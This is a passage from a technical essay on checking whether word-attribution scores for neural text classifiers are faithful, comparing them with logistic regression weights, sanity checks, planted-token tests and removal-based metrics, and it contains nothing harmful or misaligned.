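Chlenski and colleagues tested this kind of reasoning on eleven language models from four families. They call the open model a "surrogate", but nobody trained it to imitate the other model, so their design matches the separate-model comparison. For each pair of models, they compared the log-odds of the answers and the changes in log-odds after deleting one sentence or one word. The table gives the median $r^2$ across pairs for the yes-or-no questions.

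| Deleted unit | Agreement on answers | Agreement on effects of deletion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sentence | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Word | 0.719 | 0.168 |

Noise doesn't explain the result for sentences, because repeating the measurements gave an $r^2$ of at least 0.913. Across all tests, agreement on answers was higher than agreement on effects in 360 of 385 comparisons. Models from the same family sometimes agreed much more closely. Two versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters reached 0.826 for the effects of deleting sentences, but they have far more in common than a logistic regression and a transformer do.

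The gap narrows once we allow for the models' tendency to answer correctly. Among questions where the correct answer was "true", the median $r^2$ was 0.498 for answers and 0.428 for the effects of deletion. When Chlenski and colleagues kept only the questions that both models answered correctly, it was higher for effects (0.559) than for answers (0.214). Agreement on predictions, whether high or low, is therefore a poor guide to agreement on word effects.

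An $r^2$ of 0.168 corresponds to a correlation of 0.41. If the word effects of a network and a regression were correlated only that strongly, $r_{ag}$ could be anywhere from −0.03 to 0.77 even with an $r_{aw}$ of 0.9. This is only a rough illustration, since the 0.168 comes from single deletions in single prompts, and averaging a word's effects over many texts would probably raise it.

Attribution scores can differ even between two versions of the same network. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained four transformers on four datasets, then retrained each with different random starting values in the layers that produce the label. The two versions gave the same label to between 88% and 98% of texts, but the average Jaccard overlap between their top quarters of words in each text was between 56% and 68%, depending on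 the attribution method. Some of that gap may come from instability in the methods rather than a real difference between the networks.

### Networks with random weights or shuffled labels

High agreement might come from the texts, the word vectors or the attribution method rather than from what the network learned from the labels. To test this, we can replace the network's weights with random values and repeat the comparison using the same reviews, aggregation method and regression weights. The correlation should fall to about zero. A second control is to train the network on reviews with randomly shuffled labels while the regression keeps the correct ones. Unlike shuffling the scores among words, both controls preserve the texts and their word frequencies.

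The program that ignores the network would fail the random-weight control, because its scores would stay the same. But it might pass the shuffled-label control if it counts words in the network's training data, because its scores would then change with the labels even though it never runs the network.

Zafar and colleagues applied a version of the random-weight test to their transformers. These are the average overlaps for the top quarter of words, where random choice would give about 14%:

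| Attribution method | Trained and retrained | Trained and untrained |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the input. For the first three methods, the trained network's explanations were about as similar to an untrained network's as to those of a nearly identical network. SHAP did much better, which is consistent with *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023), where methods that remove inputs reliably passed random-weight tests on tabular data and images.

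However, "untrained" is misleading, because Zafar and colleagues randomised only the final layers of each trained network. On a roughly balanced set of film-review sentences, a classifier that had learned nothing should be right about half the time, but the four "untrained" networks had accuracies of 21%, 22%, 30% and 80%. They could still tell favourable sentences from unfavourable ones, though three of them mostly swapped the labels. It isn't surprising, then, that the same words mattered in the trained and "untrained" networks.

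The three gradient-based scores also had no sign, because Zafar and colleagues used the length of each word's gradient vector. If randomising the final layers reverses the network's output, signed scores will change sign but lengths will stay the same. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) makes a similar objection to the original tests on images, which also used unsigned scores. It argues that a method can fail these tests even if its scores depend on the network.

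Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, reached a more favourable result for integrated gradients. They randomised BERT one layer at a time from the top down, including the layers that Zafar and colleagues left unchanged, and kept the signs of the attribution scores. After they randomised only the top layer, the median similarity to the original scores was already close to zero. They also trained BERT on random labels, and the highlighted words in their example changed considerably.

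Their evidence comes from very few sentences, and a median near zero can be misleading. If randomising the top layer reversed the output in half the trials and left it unchanged in the rest, half the similarities would be strongly negative and half strongly positive, with a median near zero. The scores would still depend mainly on the unchanged layers. For the comparison with regression weights, it therefore makes sense to randomise the whole network many times and report the spread of $r_{aw}$ as well as its median.

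Passing these controls rules out only the crudest failures. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of attribution methods, calls them necessary but not sufficient. For example, a program could multiply the regression weights by how far the network's accuracy is above chance. Its scores would drop to zero for a random network and for one trained on shuffled labels, so it would pass both controls, even though the scores would contain no information about how the network uses any particular word.

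### Planted words

We can expose that program by training the network on a word that is absent from the regression's training data. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) developed a procedure for this using film reviews and online comments. They copied real texts, inserted made-up tokens at random positions and labelled each copy according to the token, regardless of the rest of the text. Adding these copies made the training data 20% larger. They then trained one network on the enlarged data and another on the original data.

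On test texts that all contained planted tokens, networks trained on the enlarged data were right at least 99.7% of the time. Those trained on the original data were right half the time, so nothing else in the texts indicated the label. We therefore know that the first group relied on the planted tokens, and a good attribution method should rank those tokens at the top. The table shows the share of top-ranked places held by planted tokens. In the last column, a token determined the label only if a second token was also present, so a good method should rank both at the top.

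| Attribution method | LSTM, sentences | BERT, sentences | BERT, full reviews | BERT, full reviews, two tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient (vector length) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.77 |

All four methods look excellent on the LSTM, but in single sentences, gradient times input usually missed the token that determined BERT's answer. Small changes to a method also changed its score a lot. The figures for integrated gradients on BERT use a baseline of mask tokens, and with a baseline of zeros the 0.71 falls to 0.29. Averaging the entries of the gradient vector instead of taking its length lowers the 0.99 for sentences to about 0.4.

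To use this control in a comparison with logistic regression, we would train the regression on the original reviews only. The regression then has no weight for the planted token, and neither does any scorer based on word counts from those reviews. If an attribution method ranks the token first, that ranking must come from the network. The rest of the comparison can stay the same, because the planted tokens lowered the networks' accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of at most 0.6 percentage points.

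The gradient's vector length did best on BERT here, although the plain gradient had the highest overlap with untrained networks in the study by Zafar and colleagues. These findings are compatible because a planted token affects the trained network so strongly that its gradient stands out, whereas the ranking of ordinary words may depend mostly on the layers that Zafar and colleagues left in place. Vector length can't be used for a signed comparison because it doesn't distinguish words that push the prediction in opposite directions, such as *great* and *awful*. LIME is the best signed method in the table for BERT.

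Finding a planted token doesn't prove that a method describes ordinary words correctly, because the token is unusually powerful and never occurs in the original data. Success with one planted token also didn't guarantee success with two. For the LSTM, gradient times input found all the tokens in the full reviews when only one was needed, but only 35% of them when two had to occur together. Bastings and colleagues trained each network only once, so we don't know how much these figures would vary between training runs.

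### A surrogate fitted to the network's outputs

Random weights and planted words test the attribution method, but they don't show whether the network's ordinary word effects resemble the regression weights. To test this directly, we fit a linear surrogate model to the network's log-odds on a large set of reviews and call its word weights $s$. The correlation $r_{as}$ is then better evidence of faithfulness than $r_{aw}$.

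The surrogate regression should be trained on the network's log-odds rather than its predicted labels. In the study by Lai and colleagues, BERT's predicted labels differed from the true ones for fewer than 5% of the Yelp reviews, so a regression trained on the predicted labels would be almost the same as one trained on the true labels. The log-odds also show how confident the network is, which gives the surrogate much more to learn from.

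We then need to measure how well the surrogate predicts the network's log-odds on held-out reviews. If it explains only 40% of the variation, no list of word weights can capture most of what the network does, and we learn little about the network from a high $r_{as}$. Even an accurate model can give a poor word list, as Dvořáčková and colleagues' decision tree did. In a linear surrogate, words that usually occur together can split their weight in many ways with little effect on the predictions.

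We can also use the surrogate to estimate the partial correlation that the simple comparison leaves out. Suppose that $r_{aw}$ is 0.90 and the surrogate's weights correlate with the regression weights at 0.70. If $r_{as}$ is 0.63, the product of the two, the partial correlation is zero. The attribution scores then agree with the surrogate only as far as both resemble the regression, as we'd expect from a scorer that ignores the network. If $r_{as}$ is 0.80, the partial correlation is 0.55, so the attribution scores reflect some of the network's differences from the regression. We should fit the surrogate and compute the attribution scores on different reviews, because quirks of a shared sample could create some of this agreement.

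### The case against evaluation by agreement

Researchers studying attention have used agreement to test explanations before. In 2019 Jain and Wallace argued that attention is not an explanation, partly because it correlated weakly with two established attribution methods. Other researchers then presented higher correlations as evidence that they had improved attention.

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, argued that people should stop evaluating attention this way. They computed attention scores and five sets of attribution scores for an LSTM and DistilBERT on five datasets, and gave three reasons for their view:

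- The established methods didn't agree with one another either, especially on DistilBERT, so there was no clear standard for attention to meet.
- Explanations that look alike can have uncorrelated rankings. For one sentence about a dull film, most methods highlighted similar words, but the average Kendall's tau was 0.01.
- Evaluation by agreement assumes that a single ideal ranking exists, when several different rankings might all be faithful.

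Without an outside standard, they conclude, a rank correlation shows only that two rankings are similar.

Their first reason is less decisive than it sounds, because we'd also expect low agreement if most of the methods were bad. The second applies mainly to rank correlations over all words, and other statistics avoid much of the problem. The third applies fully to regression weights. Neely and colleagues were at least comparing scores for the same network, whereas regression weights describe a different model. To treat those weights as the ideal ranking, we'd have to assume that an ideal ranking exists and that a separate model has produced it.

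Their results also show that agreement can come from shared calculations. One version of SHAP uses integrated gradients internally, and on DistilBERT its tau with integrated gradients was 0.39 to 0.55. Its tau with another version of SHAP was 0.04 to 0.18, even though both versions are supposed to approximate the same values.

Agreement also depends on a method's settings. In an earlier version of the study, *Order in the Court* (2021), the tau between LIME and integrated gradients for the LSTM was 0.25 on full film reviews and 0.62 on single sentences. In the later version it was 0.65 and 0.50. Almost all the taus that didn't involve LIME were unchanged, so the difference must come from LIME, for which Neely and colleagues had raised the number of samples from 250 to 1,000.

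They recommend trying several methods and judging whether the explanations fit human intuition for the task. This may help someone choose a useful display, but it tests plausibility, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement shouldn't decide whether an explanation is faithful.

### What agreement is good for

*Order in the Court* also gives an argument for treating agreement as evidence. If most possible rankings are bad, methods with unrelated algorithms are unlikely to produce the same bad one, so their agreement suggests that they have found something real. Neely and colleagues add that the argument fails if many different rankings are faithful.

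Logistic regression learns from word counts in labelled reviews, a very different procedure from probing a network with an attribution method. If both methods rank *great* near the top and *awful* near the bottom, the agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence. Since they share the same data, it suggests that *great* goes with favourable labels in the reviews and *awful* with unfavourable ones.

Most attribution methods receive the network and some reviews without labels, so any information in their scores about which words go with which label must come from the network. If the scores agree with the regression weights, and the agreement disappears for control networks with random weights or shuffled labels, the network must have learned some of these associations. This doesn't establish faithfulness, because the individual scores could still be wrong in many ways. But it would help someone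 check, for example, whether a network has learned a suspicious link between a person's name and a label.

The comparison is also an easy way to catch programming errors. If the software explains the unfavourable class instead of the favourable one, the correlation for the six film-review words changes from 0.99 to −0.99. If a sorting error gives each word the score of the one above it in the table, with *great* getting the score for *awful*, the correlation falls to 0.02. Mistakes in matching scores to tokens, such as forgetting the marker that BERT adds at the start of every text, can have a similar effect. Even a correlation of 0.4 over thousands of words would rule out a reversed sign or completely scrambled scores.

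This check works only for signed values, and it can't detect an error that affects both lists. If someone swaps the labels in the file used to train both the network and the regression, both will score *awful* as positive, and the correlation will be just as high.

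## What low agreement shows, and how to find its cause

If the network's own word effects correlate with the regression weights at only 0.3, then the correct agreement between attribution scores and those weights is also 0.3. People often take such low agreement as a sign that the scores are wrong.

The range formula for three correlations shows when low agreement counts against the attribution scores. Suppose the scores correlate with the regression weights at 0.3. If the network's word effects correlate with those weights at 0.9, the scores can't correlate with the effects at more than 0.69. If the effects and the weights correlate at only 0.5, the limit rises to 0.98, so the scores could still correlate almost perfectly with the effects.

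### Five causes of low agreement

- *An unreliable regression.* The weights would look quite different if we refitted the regression on fresh reviews, for example because correlated words can share their weight in many ways.
- *Weights compared with contributions.* The regression list says what one more *good* would do, while the attribution scores say what the words in each review did.
- *Averaging that cancels context effects.* A word such as *good* may have positive scores in some reviews and negative scores in others, with an average near zero.
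- *A network that uses words differently.* It may respond to negation or to combinations of words, or rely on different words that predict the label equally well.
- *Unfaithful attributions.* The scores misdescribe how the network uses the words.

The check is meant to detect only the last of these five causes. The other four can lower the correlation even if every attribution score is correct, so low agreement is weak evidence of unfaithfulness until we know its cause. Suppose we think there is a 30% chance that the scores are unfaithful, and that low agreement would occur with 90% of unfaithful sets of scores and 60% of faithful ones. Low agreement then raises the chance of unfaithfulness to only 39%.

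### Diagnosis, cheapest checks first

Once we have ruled out reversed signs and misaligned tokens, it makes sense to start with the checks that don't require running the network again.

| Check | Extra work | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Compare contributions with contributions, using one baseline | Arithmetic | If agreement rises, the two lists were measuring different things |
| Refit the regression on resampled reviews | Many quick fits | If the weights don't reproduce themselves, no scores could match them well |
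| Compare within each review | Reuses the existing scores | If agreement is high in most reviews, averaging hid it |
| Fit a surrogate to the network's log-odds | One network run per review | Whether the network's word effects resemble the regression weights |
| Remove the words on which the lists disagree | One more run per removal | Which list better predicts the network's response |
| Plant made-up words | Training a new network | Whether the method finds words that we know matter |

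Low agreement can have several causes at once. With reliabilities of 0.5 for the weights and 0.8 for the attribution scores, an observed correlation of 0.30 would correspond to about 0.47 without noise, so unreliability would explain some of the low agreement but not all.

When we compare scores within each review, the spread of agreement across reviews is more useful than the average. If agreement is high in most reviews and very low in some, we can read the low ones and look for something they share, such as the word *not* or a numerical rating.

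The two models' accuracy is another clue, and it is easy to compare. BERT was far more accurate than the linear SVM on the single sentences that Lai and colleagues tested. A network that only reproduced the SVM's word weights would also make the SVM's mistakes, so BERT must have used something else. Equal accuracy wouldn't prove that a network had reproduced the SVM's weights.

The surrogate can show how the network differs from the regression. If it predicts the network's log-odds well on held-out reviews but has different weights from the regression, the network probably relies on different words. If it predicts them poorly, the network probably relies on negation or word combinations. In either case, low agreement is not evidence against the attribution scores. The scores are suspect if the surrogate is accurate and its weights match the regression's, but the scores match neither set of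 weights.

### Removing the disputed words

If the cause is still unclear, we can use the network's own responses as a tie-breaker:

1. Put both lists on a common scale, for example by dividing each by its root mean square, and select the words whose values differ most.
2. Take held-out reviews that contain a selected word, and record the network's log-odds with the word and after removing or replacing every occurrence of it.
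3. Average the change for each word, and see which list predicts these averages better.

If $L(x)$ is the network's log-odds for review $x$, and $n_j$ reviews contain word $j$, the average removal effect is

$$d_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{x\,\ni\, j}\big[L(x)-L(x\setminus j)\big]$$

In the film-review example, the third-strongest word is *good* by regression weight and *slow* by attribution score. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that removing *good* lowers the network's log-odds by 0.15 on average and removing *slow* raises them by 0.30.

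| | good | slow | Size of *good* relative to *slow* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Regression weight | 1.0 | −0.8 | 1.25 |
| Mean attribution score | 0.20 | −0.25 | 0.80 |
| Mean removal effect | 0.15 | −0.30 | 0.50 |

*Slow* has the larger effect, which matches the attribution scores but not the regression weights. The disagreement over third place therefore comes from a difference between the network and the regression, and isn't evidence against the scores. However, the scores do overstate *good* relative to *slow*.

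The result also needs to be based on enough reviews. If removal effects have a standard deviation of 0.6 across reviews, the difference of 0.15 has a standard error of about 0.085 with 100 reviews per word, so it could be due to chance. With 400, the standard error falls to 0.042.

With a real vocabulary, we could select the 100 words on which the two lists disagree most and correlate their removal effects with each list. This selection favors words with a large random error in one list, so the less reliable list will tend to correlate less well. That is another reason to check reliability first.

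If the regression weights predict the removal effects better, we have good evidence that the attribution scores are unfaithful, at least for these words. If neither list predicts them, both may be wrong about the network, or removing one word at a time may be the wrong test.

The tie-breaker also favours some attribution methods. Leave-one-word-out has an obvious advantage because it computes its scores in the same way, and LIME and SHAP also rely on removing words. Zaman and Belinkov suspect a similar bias in standard removal tests, because methods that perturb the input did relatively better on those tests than in their own comparison of translations. We can reduce the advantage by replacing words in a way the attribution method didn't use.

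### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The standard removal tests evaluate a whole ranking of words. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the class that the network predicts for the full text, and let $R$ be the set of words that the explanation ranks highest. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x\setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(R)$$

where $x\setminus R$ is the text without those words and $p(R)$ is the probability when only those words remain. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency count in the explanation's favour. Researchers often average each measure over several sizes of $R$, such as the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

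Suppose the network gives a review log-odds of 2.0, which fall to 0.8 without *great* and to 1.5 when only *great* remains. The corresponding probabilities are 0.88, 0.69 and 0.82, so the comprehensiveness of *great* is 0.19 and its sufficiency is 0.06.

We could calculate both measures for the regression's ranking and the attribution ranking on the same network. Removing only the words the two rankings place differently is more sensitive, because if the rankings share most of their top words, we'd otherwise delete nearly the same words for both and learn little.

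Comprehensiveness removes several words together, which is an advantage when one word can make up for the loss of another. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) studied this with decision models, which are language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers. Delaunay instructed them to classify a routine medical note as needing immediate care if it contained either of two code words, such as *velvet* or *cobalt*. When a note contained both, deleting one left the probability at 0.97 or higher. Code words filled only 71% of the top two places in the leave-one-word-out rankings, compared with 100% for SHAP.

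Many film reviews probably have several words that are each enough to reveal the verdict, much like the news articles in Patil's masking test, so we should remove disputed words in pairs as well as one at a time.

### The objection that removal produces unnatural text

Removing *good* from "the film is good" leaves a broken sentence. Zaman and Belinkov object that if the prediction then changes, the cause may be the odd text rather than the loss of an important word. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, add that a network is unlikely to reach its prediction for a damaged text in the same way as for the original. The damage also varies between words. "A slow film" is still normal English without *slow*, so the tie-breaker may disturb the network more when we remove *good*.

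Removing one word from a 200-word review is a small change, so the objection applies much more strongly to sufficiency, which may delete 99% of the text. We can also measure the damage by removing neutral words from similar positions, such as *recent* from "the film is recent", and subtracting their average effect. Alternatively, we can replace *good* with a neutral adjective, which keeps the sentence grammatical. The result then depends on the adjective chosen, so it's better to average over several.

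A procedure called ROAR retrains the network on texts with words removed, so such texts resemble its training data. But the retrained network is no longer the one we wanted to explain.

Zhao and Aletras propose a softer form of removal. If a word's attribution score is 0.8, their version of comprehensiveness sets each number in the word's vector to zero with a probability of 0.8. They checked how often a real attribution method did better than random scores for the same text on each test. With softer removal, the average rose from 39% to 53% for comprehensiveness and from 35% to 46% for sufficiency.

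The new figures are better but still close to a coin toss. They may understate how well the tests work, because ties count as failures and both tests treat any rise in probability as no change, which makes ties more likely. Also, a vector with most of its entries set to zero may not be a more natural input for a network than a missing word.

Zaman and Belinkov avoid removing words by comparing attribution scores across translations of the same text. Their measure separated attribution methods much more clearly, with a standard deviation of 0.25, compared with 0.01 for comprehensiveness and 0.02 for sufficiency. They blame the narrow spread of the removal tests on noise from the unnatural text that removal creates.

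A wide spread doesn't make a test valid, though. The second-highest correlation between languages, 0.70, came from a method that takes its scores from the activity inside one layer of the network. Those scores were the same whichever output Zaman and Belinkov used the method to explain. Scores can therefore be consistent across translations without explaining why the network gave a particular output.

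### Deleting words compared with masking them

Delaunay compared deletion with masking, which replaces each word with a placeholder. He tested a small decision model with 0.8 billion parameters on 100 texts. Some were sentence pairs, where the model judged whether one sentence followed from the other, and others were artificial emergency notes, where it judged how urgent the case was. The table gives comprehensiveness on the probability scale for the words that LIME ranked highest and for random words.

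| Task | LIME, deletion | LIME, mask | Random, deletion | Random, mask |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sentence pairs, three answers | 0.663 | 0.577 | 0.195 | 0.297 |
| Sentence pairs, yes or no | 0.569 | 0.475 | 0.156 | 0.234 |
| Emergency notes, three answers | 0.464 | 0.406 | 0.056 | 0.111 |
| Emergency notes, yes or no | 0.455 | 0.405 | 0.052 | 0.086 |

Masking words instead of deleting them lowered comprehensiveness for every attribution method, which Delaunay takes as confirmation that the placeholder is unfamiliar to the model. The rise in comprehensiveness for random words is more direct evidence, because masking an arbitrary word affected the model's answer more than deleting it did. The result may not carry over to BERT, which was pretrained on masked text.

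When two methods score closely, the choice between deletion and masking can also decide which one comes out ahead. On both tasks with three answers, LIME narrowly beat SHAP with deletion and narrowly lost with masking. It's sensible to run the tie-breaker with both deletion and masking, and to trust only a result that holds in both.

Delaunay reports changes in log-odds only for deletion. The methods ranked in the same order as on the probability scale in three of the four tasks, but SHAP overtook LIME on the emergency notes with three answers. The scale made a clearer difference when he compared SHAP computed on probabilities with SHAP computed on log-odds across four models. The two versions did not differ significantly when comprehensiveness was measured in probabilities (p = 0.61), but the log-odds version did better when comprehensiveness was measured in log-odds (p = 0.004).

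The tie-breaker should use log-odds, which is the scale of the regression weights and doesn't hide changes in confident predictions.

### When tests of faithfulness disagree

Shanklin and colleagues prove that faithfulness tests can conflict, using a constructed model with four inputs, which we can think of as words. With all four words present, the model's score is 20. Removing only the first word lowers it by 12, only the second by 3, only the third by 2, and only the fourth by 1. The table compares three explanations, each of which scores every word.

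| Scores for the four words | Top two words | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | First and second | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Second and third | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Third and fourth | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does better on one test. Removing only the third or only the fourth word has little effect, but removing both lowers the score by 19, so each makes up for the loss of the other. The example doesn't show how common such conflicts are in real networks.

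Infidelity, as calculated here, compares each word's score with the effect of removing that word alone. The tie-breaker makes much the same comparison, so it would favor the first explanation, even though the other two tests rank that explanation last.

The paper's loan example shows how this could mislead us about SHAP. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the log-odds of a refusal by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. SHAP splits the joint effect into 2 for credit history and 2 for credit use, so it ranks both below missed payments. Correcting either of them alone would lower the log-odds by 4, so a removal test ranks both above missed payments. SHAP would lose the tie-breaker here even though its scores are correct by its own definition.

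Shanklin and colleagues think the right way to treat joint effects depends on what the explanation is for. An applicant who wants to know which single correction would help most needs the removal effects. But if either of two problems were enough to cause a refusal, correcting only one would change nothing, and someone relying on the removal effects would wrongly conclude that neither problem mattered.

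We could instead remove random groups of words and correlate the change in the network's output with the sum of each list's scores for the group. This test, called faithfulness correlation, at least takes joint effects into account. However, Shanklin and colleagues show that with one weighting of group sizes, a variant of it ranks sets of reasons exactly as Shapley values do. Which words we remove together can therefore determine which list scores higher.
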